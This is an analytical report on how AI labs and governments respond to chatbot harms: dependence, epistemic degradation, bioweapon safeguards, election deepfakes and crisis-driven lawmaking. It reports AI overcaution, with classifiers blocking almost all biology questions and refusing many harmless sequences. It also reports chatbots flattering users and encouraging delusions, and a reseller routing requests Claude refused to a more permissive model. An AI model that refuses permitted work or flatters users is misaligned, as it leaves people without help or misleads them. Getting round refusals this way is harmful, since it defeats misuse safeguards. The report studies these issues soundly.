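The steps taken so far vary widely in how much they could change. A company can measure a harm without reducing it, and can state a principle that its model doesn't follow. A product change can reduce the harm directly, but the company can reverse it, whereas a rule with penalties is harder to abandon.

| Kind of step | Against dependence | Against lost skill and epistemic degradation |
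|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Tests for emotional reliance before release | Tests of political even-handedness and accuracy |
| Stated principle | Respect for users' real-world relationships | Respect for users' independent thinking |
| Product change | Retrained replies, break reminders | Study modes, less flattery |
| Enforceable rule | State laws on minors, China's rules as drafted | EU ban on seriously harmful manipulation |

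#### Measurement

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs on new models. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, OpenAI's automated scoring rated an updated GPT-5 as behaving as intended 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that unsatisfactory replies in real conversations involving emotional reliance had fallen by about 80%.

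OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the test and graded the results. The clinicians it consulted agreed with each other on only 71–77% of replies to mental health conversations, so there is no single correct standard to grade against. When Common Sense Media tested whether ChatGPT for Teens acted like a friend, most replies were much the same before and after the launch. The two tests used different prompts and models, so they don't directly contradict each other. But OpenAI's test measures whether a reply looks right to a grader, and a chatbot could pass it while its users became more dependent.

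For epistemic degradation, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in late 2025. Anthropic's test gives a model similar requests from opposing political sides and checks whether both get equally good help. This is useful, but it wouldn't detect a loss of variety, because a perfectly even-handed model could still steer everyone towards the same neutral essay.

The accuracy of chatbots' answers is easier for outsiders to track. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first in a series of reports from a benchmark of how far people can trust chatbots. If Full Fact keeps asking comparable questions, the series could become the kind of regular indicator that helped with lead, although it would measure the accuracy of answers rather than of people's beliefs.

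#### Stated principles

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In October 2025 the company made it explicit that the models should support users' relationships with other people and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to mental distress. A year later it reorganised the document around five values, including human agency.

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to protect users' ability to reason for themselves and to avoid encouraging reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. By this standard, Claude can simply provide working code unless the user wants to learn to program, in which case it should help them learn.

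These documents do more than a press release if the companies use them in training, as Anthropic does with its constitution. But they mitigate harm only if they change how the models behave. Sharma and colleagues collected their data a month before the constitution came out, so Anthropic could repeat the study to see whether the rates have fallen. A fall wouldn't prove that the constitution was responsible, since newer models differ in many ways, but finding no fall would be informative.

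#### Product changes

OpenAI says it retrained ChatGPT so that, when people prefer it to human company, it encourages them to keep up their other relationships. It also added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance and flattery. These changes apply to adults as well as children, so the companies' response to dependence isn't limited to the groups in the lawsuits.

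The reminders are probably the weakest of these measures, since they hardly ever appeared in the tests of ChatGPT for Teens.

Several companies have also introduced study modes that give hints, as ChatGPT for Teens does. The fraction experiments suggest this approach is right, since people who asked for hints did about as well as those without AI. Rosen (2026), in *Is AI making us dumber?*, likewise concludes that AI weakens learning when it replaces effort and that tools that guide people may protect their skills.

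Feedback may help people who would rather be given the answer. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people received feedback about their own thinking as they worked through problems with an AI assistant. People who had asked for one answer asked for the next one 55.9% of the time with the feedback, compared with 69.7% without it. The feedback didn't noticeably improve how well they judged their own understanding.

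#### Enforceable rules

In the United States, the strongest rules on dependence, such as California's time limits for minors, protect children. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for AI services that imitate human personality, which would protect adults too. The draft would bar companies from aiming to replace users' social contact or make them addicted. Companies would also have to look for signs of dependence, step in when they find it, and prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

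China's approach covers adults, whom critics say Western rules leave out, but it requires companies to monitor their users' emotional states. That is a serious drawback in a country where the government also controls what chatbots may say about politics. It would be a concern elsewhere too, because a company can't detect dependence without analysing very private conversations.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban could apply to both dependence and epistemic degradation, and companies that break it can face fines of up to 7% of their worldwide turnover. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, including manipulation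 of large populations.

A ban on manipulation fits a chatbot that pressures lonely users to keep talking. It fits gradual dependence less well, because a regulator would have to show a technique, a change in behaviour and significant harm. It hardly fits epistemic degradation when nobody is trying to mislead anyone. For example, a model that makes a million essays slightly blander isn't manipulating the writers in any ordinary sense. The European Commission has also been working on a Digital Fairness Act, which is meant to address addictive design, among other things.

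### Why dependence has more rules

American law came to address dependence largely through child-safety cases such as Adam Raine's. Epistemic degradation has no comparable case. The closest are those in which a chatbot encouraged a person's delusions, and the public understandably sees these as a mental health problem rather than part of a wider decline in reasoning.

Lack of attention doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to fixing this harm. In the summer of 2026, major publications ran articles such as the South China Morning Post's *Is artificial intelligence causing a rise in natural human stupidity?* (2026). In a survey of American health workers cited by Scientific American, 77% of physicians worried about losing their skills by relying too much on AI. But the harm has no victim who can sue and no obvious company to blame.

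Governments also have good reasons to be more cautious here. Unlike a limit on how long a child can use a chatbot, a law against making people's beliefs less accurate would require someone to decide what is true. Whoever enforced it would gain a great deal of power over public debate, and in the United States the law would also face strong free speech objections.

Competition may reduce some epistemic degradation without regulation. Customers want correct answers, journalists can publicize wrong ones, and accuracy improved between the BBC's two studies. Customers have less reason to complain about an essay that sounds like everybody else's, or about an assistant that spares them the effort of thinking. Visible errors are therefore more likely to decrease than these less visible harms.

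Sánchez recommends measuring how well doctors perform both with AI and without it. Hospitals and professional bodies could do this routinely and bring back unaided practice where results had slipped, which might restore lost skills. Most chatbot users have no equivalent body to do this for them.

### Should governments wait for better evidence?

Someone could conclude from this evidence that companies and regulators have been right to hold back. The effects are mostly small and tend to be smaller still in the best replications, and the benefits are sometimes large. A rule that discouraged people from using chatbots might leave some lonelier and send others back to search engines that repeat more propaganda. Earlier worries about new technology have often been exaggerated too.

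This is a strong argument against broad restrictions on adults but a weaker one for doing nothing, because the evidence is thin partly because the harm is diffuse. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before the trial with MIT. ChatGPT already had a huge number of users by then. One of the researchers described the work as "going into the darkness". Jiao and colleagues also found that incident databases are more likely to include sudden events than harms that accumulate in private.

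Detecting small effects also takes large studies. A simple two-group trial needs about 12,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, although adjusting for participants' starting scores would reduce that number. Most university departments could not run a trial that large, but it would involve only a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI could, for example, give randomly chosen volunteers a less warm version for six months and survey everyone before and after. As long as only the companies can easily run such trials, waiting for evidence means letting them decide whether any is produced.

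Missing evidence of harm does not show that harm is hidden. If it did, no result could count in a company's favour. When researchers looked more closely at Norwegian endoscopists and at political arguments on Reddit, they did not find the expected damage. Dependence may be a serious problem for a small group and no problem for most people, in which case limits on everyone would be a mistake.

Different steps should require different amounts of evidence. Requiring large AI companies to run comparable surveys and let outsiders check them is a small burden, and worth doing even if the harm proves minor. Changing a default, such as how readily a chatbot flatters people, needs somewhat more evidence, but a company can undo it. A legal limit on how long adults may talk to a chatbot should need much more.

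Even a requirement to measure could backfire if regulators attached penalties to the results too soon. If a government had fined companies whenever the standard similarity score rose, it would have punished them for an increase caused by people on Stack Exchange writing longer answers.

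## Safeguards built before any public disaster

AI labs have spent heavily on stopping people from using chatbots to make biological or chemical weapons, although nobody has traced a public disaster involving such weapons to a chatbot. This is the strongest counterexample to the claim that labs fix only visible harms. The labs had no victim, lawsuit or scandal to respond to, and the safeguards annoyed paying customers.

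The implications for diffuse harms are less clear. A biological attack would be about as visible as a harm can get, so the labs may have been responding to a visible event they could foresee.

### From a test to a safeguard

These safeguards come from safety frameworks, which companies began publishing in 2023. In announcing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the original idea as a set of if-then commitments. The company tests a new model and adds a required safeguard if the model's capabilities cross a threshold the company set in advance. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help novices with basic training create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

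A framework like this doesn't need an incident to trigger it. The company also chooses the safeguard before it knows which product will need it, when it faces less commercial pressure to decide that the danger is small.

The tests rarely give a clear answer. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. But making a weapon takes far more than passing a test, so the results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

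*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tries to make the threshold less arbitrary by using records of past plots. Plotters used a biological agent in 23 of 89 plots with an apparent intent to release one, so the framework sets its threshold for the likelihood of use at 26%. With so few plots, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 35%.

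### What the labs did

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company hadn't yet determined whether the model needed them, and had begun work on them when its best model didn't. The protections included classifiers for a narrow range of weapons-related content and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model.

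OpenAI similarly said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) that it was unacceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks by itself, as High capability in biology and chemistry, the first launch it had treated this way, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. OpenAI admitted in the *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

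By 2026 the safeguards had become much more restrictive. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched the model in June with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. In August the company rewrote the rules its classifiers follow, which cut these blocks by about 85%. It still blocks work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used for either medicine or weapons.

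Such attacks are so rare that it is hard to know whether any of this has prevented one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives some idea of how the safeguards perform. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development, though Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. In one case, the classifiers confined a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models. In another, a platform that resold access to Claude began using a competitor's more permissive model for the requests that Claude refused. One lab's safeguards may therefore achieve little if other labs don't have similar ones.

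#### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers increased the computing needed to run its models by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. A later version increased computing by only about 1% and refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

Those averages include people who use Claude for unrelated tasks, such as writing emails. If one harmless query in a thousand concerns advanced biology, a classifier could block half of those and still refuse only 0.05% of all harmless queries. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how Claude models screen biological sequences and found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused 38% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused only 7% of the harmless sequences while still refusing most of the toxins.

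The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). Anthropic therefore accepted a commercial cost to prevent a harm that hadn't happened, which contradicts the strong claim that companies don't do this.

### Why the labs acted early

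There are at least four possible explanations, and each makes different predictions about diffuse harms.

| Explanation | Prediction for dependence | Prediction for epistemic degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Labs expect the harm to be visible | Safeguards against suicides, few against slow reliance | Safeguards against a dramatic deepfake, few against gradual decline |
| A measurable test exists | Safeguards once there is an accepted test | Work on wrong answers before work on weaker reasoning |
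| Staff and outside researchers pressed for it | More action as clinicians organise | Little action until researchers agree on a remedy |
| Governments asked for it | Protection mainly for children | Little action in the United States, perhaps more in Europe |

#### Expected visibility

A company may act early because it expects a harm to be visible, meaning sudden and easy to blame on its product. Biological and chemical attacks are easy to picture because people remember real ones, such as the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway and the 2001 anthrax letters.

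OpenAI's choice of risks fits this explanation well. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas, including biological and chemical capabilities. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Growing dependence would probably not meet the last condition, however many people it affected. The first version, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion, the category closest to epistemic degradation. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion, leaving it to other policies, such as limits on political campaigning.

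But severity could explain much of the same pattern. Suppose safeguards remove a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a biological attack that kills ten million people. They would save an average of 1,000 lives a year, which would be worth a lot of money and inconvenience even if nobody traced the attack to a chatbot. Investigators might not, since a deliberate outbreak can look like a natural one.

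Like the expected-cost model, expected visibility can explain almost any safeguard after the fact, because almost any disaster seems vivid once somebody has imagined it. The explanation would be weaker if a company spent as much to prevent a slow, untraceable harm as it spent to prevent a vivid one it considered equally severe.

#### Tests, experts and governments

Having a test for a harm only partly explains why a company builds safeguards against it. Both companies activated their safeguards when the tests were inconclusive, so a clear measurement can't have persuaded them. OpenAI also tests for emotional reliance but doesn't track it under its framework.

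There is a better case that expert pressure led to these safeguards. Anthropic hoped its policy would force its staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. OpenAI says it consulted outside experts throughout its biology work. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested ChatGPT agent. NTI's *Risky Business* later praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. Biosecurity already had a profession devoted to preventing disasters, as earthquake policy had engineers. Clinicians are starting to play that role for dependence. People who study epistemic degradation are spread across medicine, education and politics, and haven't agreed on a safeguard to ask for.

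Most of this evidence comes from the companies, which would rather credit their principles than outside pressure. Governments had asked for some of this safety work. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy, seven AI companies promised the White House to test their models for dangers, including biological ones. But nobody could enforce that promise, and the strictest safeguards came in 2025 and 2026, after US policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Government requests may have helped start the work, but they don't explain why it continued.

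The most likely reason for these early safeguards seems to be that experts and staff were worried about a specific, extremely severe event. If so, a lab can act on a harm before anyone is hurt, but concern about dependence may have to become equally specific to have the same effect.

### The 2024 elections

AI companies also prepared for the 2024 elections in dozens of countries. Many people feared that a convincing deepfake would change a result. An election has a fixed date and a large audience, so a failure would have been highly visible.

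On 15 January 2024 OpenAI published a plan under which its image generator would refuse to depict real candidates and ChatGPT would direct Americans with voting questions to an official information site. It also barred people from building campaigning tools with its models, as a precaution against a more diffuse harm, until it knew more about how persuasive the models were. In February, 20 technology companies signed an accord in Munich promising to help detect and label deceptive election content.

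The companies made these preparations before any deepfake had clearly decided an election, though they had some prompting. A fake recording of a Slovak politician had spread days before an election in September 2023. Six days after OpenAI published its plan, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

As far as researchers can tell, AI disinformation did not swing any major election in 2024. *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (Stockwell et al., 2024), from the Alan Turing Institute, found no evidence that it had measurably changed the US result, though the researchers lacked good data on how it affected voters. The institute had counted only 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content across the British, French and European elections. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that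 fact-checkers rated on its apps around major elections that year.

This doesn't show that the safeguards worked. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of US candidates in the month before the election, but most of the people asking may only have wanted a joke. Anyone determined to make such an image could use Grok, which had few restrictions. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that half weren't meant to deceive, and argued that people could have made similar versions of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The danger was probably smaller than the companies had feared.

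Slower dangers may have deserved more attention. Stockwell and colleagues worried that deepfakes were making people doubt genuine material. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the presidential candidates. When it argued for Kamala Harris, it moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. The researchers had told the chatbot to persuade people, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary chatbots changed any votes. But refusing to generate images of candidates would not prevent this kind of influence.

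### Promises that a company can rewrite

Sceptics point out that the labs wrote these commitments themselves and can loosen them. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay from May 2025, made this argument as Anthropic was about to activate its stricter protections. On 14 May, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard the model had to meet. Anthropic's version history (2026) shows that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but its timing invites suspicion.

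A larger change came on 24 February 2026. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, and that it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The company replaced the promise with safety goals that it describes as nonbinding and said it would openly grade its own progress. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

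Anthropic argues in its defence that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It cites a RAND report's conclusion that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers isn't currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. That is a fair reason to revise an impossible promise, but also a reason to doubt similar promises from other labs, since competitive pressure against a safeguard is strongest when it is expensive.

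Anthropic kept its biological safeguards through the rewrite and introduced stricter ones with Fable 5 four months later. The sceptics are right that a lab can withdraw a promise, and Anthropic could still withdraw these safeguards. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, objects that Anthropic blocked suspicious biology research voluntarily and that no legal guardrails exist.

California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. These rules make it harder for a lab to abandon its framework quietly, though labs still have a lot of freedom to choose their own thresholds. None of the three requires a comparable framework for the risk that adults gradually become dependent on AI.

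## Whether public attention produces lasting and well-aimed fixes

A lab can withdraw a voluntary safeguard, so a lasting fix often depends on a law, and laws often depend on public attention. But legislators responding to that attention may act before anyone knows what went wrong, and companies may weaken the law once the public loses interest. Legal scholars have argued for two decades over which danger is worse, mostly in work about financial scandals.

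### Laws written in a hurry

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, is a leading critic of laws passed in response to crises. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), she argues that legislators feel they have to act in a financial crisis before anyone understands its causes. They have no time to design a remedy, so they adopt one that somebody was already promoting, often for a different problem. This closely resembles Kingdon's account of policy windows, but Romano thinks the result is usually a bad law.

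Romano's main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. The Act requires independent audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's accounts. In *Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), Romano reports that no study had found a link between these committees' independence and a company's performance. She also found little evidence that the Act's main governance rules reduced audit failures, which are a more relevant test than performance for rules meant to prevent fraud.

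The Dodd-Frank Act, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, left much of the detail to regulators. It called for 400 new rules, and regulators had missed 104 deadlines by the act's first anniversary. It also did nothing about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies that Romano considers the crisis's "ground zero".

Such mistakes can last because American laws are hard to repeal. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from one of Sarbanes-Oxley's audit requirements. Romano therefore wants laws passed in a crisis to expire after five or six years unless Congress renews them. By then, legislators should know more about what caused the crisis and what the law has done.

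Romano's own evidence suggests that haste is only part of the problem. Banking regulators from the leading economies spent six years, from 1998 to 2004, agreeing on a set of rules called Basel II. They had more expertise than Congress and less pressure to hurry. Yet she thinks the Basel rules made the 2008 crisis worse by encouraging banks everywhere to hold the same kinds of mortgage assets. She blames political bargaining and the difficulty of predicting how banks would respond.

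### Why a crisis may be the only chance

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, starts from Olson's point that large, scattered groups rarely organise. Investors are such a group, so the financial industry usually gets its way, according to a summary of his argument in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012). A major crisis changes this temporarily by encouraging "political entrepreneurs" to take on the cost of organising investors. If Coffee is right, legislators who don't pass a law hastily after a crisis will often not pass one at all.

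Coffee also objects to expiry dates, because he expects the financial industry to dominate the review. Romano answers that many American states have reviewed their agencies in this way since the 1970s, with fairly good results. She concedes that the research is limited and mostly qualitative.

Dodd-Frank's later history supports Coffee's argument. Coffee (2018) observes that nearly all changes to US financial regulation since 2012, less than two years after the law passed, had loosened the rules. He thinks the law's most useful part may have been its stress tests, which check whether a bank could survive a severe downturn. Congress weakened those too in 2018, when it raised the threshold at which banks automatically face the strictest rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, was below the new threshold, although the tests of the time might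 not have caught its problem.

Crisis laws can therefore be hard to repeal but easy to weaken. For dependence on chatbots, Coffee's worry seems more pressing. People who have become slightly too reliant on a chatbot are the kind of scattered group he describes, and few would defend an expiring law. Romano's worry also matters, because a rule written for the chatbots of 2026 may not suit those of 2031. Legislators could require a review after five years but keep the law in force unless they act to change it.

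### What separates real change from cosmetic change

*Policy Shock*, a 2017 book by the historian Edward Balleisen and colleagues, examines how several industrialised democracies responded to oil spills and nuclear accidents. Some governments tightened standards, demanded more transparency or reorganised their agencies. Others made cosmetic changes that masked inaction.

In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, a presentation on the same project, Balleisen (2014) lists several conditions that make significant change more likely: reformers already have a blocked proposal, the harm is severe, there are clear villains and victims, people think something similar could happen to them, and further crises keep up the pressure.

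The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 shows that distance alone doesn't determine whether people feel at risk. Germany, thousands of miles away, closed eight reactors that year and its last three in 2023, while neighbouring France continued to get most of its electricity from nuclear power. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and had delayed the phase-out only months before the accident, so the government had a plan to return to.

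Balleisen raises the possibility that the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill led to only limited or cosmetic change. The US government broke up the agency that had both collected money from oil companies and policed their safety, but Congress passed no major law on drilling safety. Britain had gone further after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. It moved offshore safety to a different regulator and required operators to show that each platform was safe.

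Chatbot deaths meet most of Balleisen's conditions, while slowly growing dependence on chatbots meets few. He also finds that reform often takes a decade or more, by which time Downs would expect the public to have lost interest. Bad press seems to affect platforms' own rules for only about three months. Balleisen suggests creating a permanent, independent body to investigate crises, like the US agency that investigates plane crashes. It could keep studying chatbot deaths after reporters had moved on.

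### The risks of making AI a political issue

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that campaigners should want more attention. In *Seductive Salience*, he argues that once part of AI policy becomes a major political issue, the outcome depends more on the economy and voters' other grievances than on the merits of the policy. If unemployment rises during a debate about AI and jobs, for example, people will blame AI whatever the real cause.

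Leicht wants experts and companies to settle policies that need precision, such as rules for the most advanced models, before the public takes much interest. For issues that will become prominent anyway, he recommends preparing workable proposals in advance. He accepts that this delays the public's say, but thinks voters can judge the results afterwards.

He also points out that many of AI's benefits are diffuse. A little more economic growth or an earlier drug is hard to credit to AI, while a local disruption is obvious. Public attention may therefore lead to rules that are too strict as well as rules that are too weak. If a state banned teenagers from using chatbots, voters would hear about the deaths that prompted the ban, but nobody could identify the teenagers whom chatbots would have helped.

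Leicht thinks attention is better for blocking a policy than for designing one. People ranging from artists in Nashville to those who fear human extinction helped defeat proposals to stop states from regulating AI, but they don't agree on what to pass instead.

Leicht's essay relies on examples rather than a systematic test, and California's Adam's Law is a partial counterexample. Highly publicised deaths prompted that law, yet it is detailed and passed almost unanimously. Quiet negotiation also favours groups that already have access to policymakers, as Coffee's argument implies. Leicht replies that supporters of AI regulation now have that access and are well funded. This is probably truer of those concerned with catastrophic risks than of those concerned with dependence or epistemic degradation.

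### Which risks move people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want to make AI a bigger political issue. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they tested which messages would be most likely to get people to act, for instance by signing a petition. They surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 using 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. This format forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they might call everything important.

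Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst on average. According to the paper's abstract, extinction came last in every demographic group, but in the paper's results it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that it is hard to keep people's attention on diffuse or long-term threats. But the winning theme, jobs, is largely a diffuse harm, since few people who can't find work could trace their situation to a particular AI product. A better explanation may be that people respond to harms they can imagine happening to them or their families. If so, dependence would have a better chance than extinction of holding their attention. The paper also reports a five-country survey from June 2025, before the Raine lawsuit, in which 60% of people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and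 57% about its effect on jobs.

The message test only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show how many people would act on even the best one. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as a reason for political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Can fixing a visible problem make things worse?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, argues that solving some safety problems could do more harm than good. He calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it. If they won't release a model until researchers have solved its legible problems, solving those problems brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the problems they don't understand. He concludes that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

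His main concern is catastrophe from very advanced AI, and a legible problem isn't quite the same as a visible harm, but something similar could happen with chatbots. Suppose 10 million teenagers use a chatbot and 2% of them become dependent on it. The company improves the chatbot's crisis responses, parents feel reassured, and the number of teenage users rises to 15 million. The chatbot is now safer in a crisis, but if 2% of users still become dependent, the number of dependent teenagers has risen from 200,000 to 300,000.

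The main objection to Wei Dai's argument is that leaders don't reliably wait, even when everyone can see the problem. The Pentagon gave xAI a contract despite Grok's antisemitic posts, and labs release models they know people can jailbreak. If a company would release its model anyway, fixing the visible problem does some good and loses little time. Leaders do sometimes wait, as OpenAI did with a training run after the Hugging Face break-in, so the argument may apply mainly to the most alarming failures.

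Researchers who work on a visible problem can also learn what they need to solve a harder one. But some fixes make a hidden problem worse. For example, training models on users' ratings encouraged flattery.

### Who writes the law

Once public attention has made a law likely, a company may gain more from shaping it than from opposing it. Companies had many bills to shape in 2026, when Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states.

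Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes six of these bills, in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. As of March 2026 they closely resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but critics thought they were weaker in three ways:

- All but Georgia's exempted chatbots that are part of another service, which could include popular ones from Google and Meta.
- They limited victims' ability to sue, and the most restrictive let only the state's attorney general enforce the law.
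- They narrowed the circumstances in which a company had to treat a user as a child. Hawaii's, for example, required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty".

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing. The evidence that Google helped write the exemptions is circumstantial, and the company didn't respond to Transformer's questions about its role. An executive at the Chamber of Progress, a trade group Google belongs to, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see".

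Some of these terms can be reasonably defended, since stricter age checks can threaten everyone's privacy. The industry was also divided over the Hawaii bill. Google supported it, but the trade group NetChoice opposed it, citing vague standards and heavy penalties in its *Testimony in Opposition to Hawaii SB 3001* (2026). Consumer groups have drafted their own model law, EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026).

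Industry support did not always lead to a narrow law. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists 11 states that had passed chatbot laws by June and describes those of Colorado, Idaho and Nebraska as among the broadest in scope. But a law that covers many products can still address few harms. California's first chatbot law, SB 243, became considerably narrower and lost some of its supporters as it went through the legislature, according to the magazine Governing.

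Companies can also influence which harms legislators think need new rules. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* criticizes Google for wanting a special regulator for the most advanced models while leaving more familiar harms largely to existing law. Google's plan, *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America*, does include some protection against dependence, as its proposals for protecting minors include a federal ban on "gamified rewards."

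### Does attention to visible harms leave less for diffuse ones?

Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, an advocacy group, told Transformer that weak chatbot laws would let legislators feel they had "fixed the problem". If he is right, a law about suicide could make a later law about dependence less likely. But the deaths could also attract legislators, researchers and money that would otherwise have gone to issues unrelated to AI.

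In the short term, attention is limited. The Olympics can push a foreign disaster off the evening news, and a legislature has time for only so many bills. According to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, Iowa enacted a 2026 law to protect minors from extreme harms, while a bill on manipulative features failed. The focus on extreme harms may have crowded out the bill on manipulative features, but another bill on extreme harms also failed, and the manipulative features bill might have failed without any competition.

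More of the evidence suggests that attention to visible harms increases the total effort to fix AI harms. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until the press covered suicides linked to chatbots in late August 2025. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests two months after the Raine family sued the company.

Legislators have also addressed harms other than suicide. Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026) reports that, after families sued OpenAI, a proposal in Washington included a ban on manipulative techniques that "prolong an emotional relationship" with a child. The law the state passed restricts such techniques, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Georgia's law was one of the six bills that worried critics, but it also covers some manipulative features, according to Public Citizen.

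Public concern about one AI risk doesn't seem to reduce concern about others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present-day harms. However, survey respondents don't have to choose between worries, while a safety team has to decide how to spend its time. Figures on how AI companies divided their safety staff before and after the lawsuits would be better evidence, but the companies don't publish them.

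The extra effort has mostly focused on the harm that prompted it. The new rules on manipulative features mainly protect children from companion-like chatbots, and few legislators have gone on to consider whether adults are reasoning less well.

Better measurement might help labs and regulators address less visible harms too. Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute told a 2026 conference that governments needed whistleblowers and internal studies before they had enough evidence to act on social media. He expects private conversations with chatbots to be even harder to study, and warned that without better data "we will be left with horrible cases" (Bracy, 2026, *AI risks are here*). When a death draws public attention, campaigners could use it to demand regular surveys of users as well as crisis safeguards. Congress took a similar approach after Bhopal, when it required reports on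 routine emissions.
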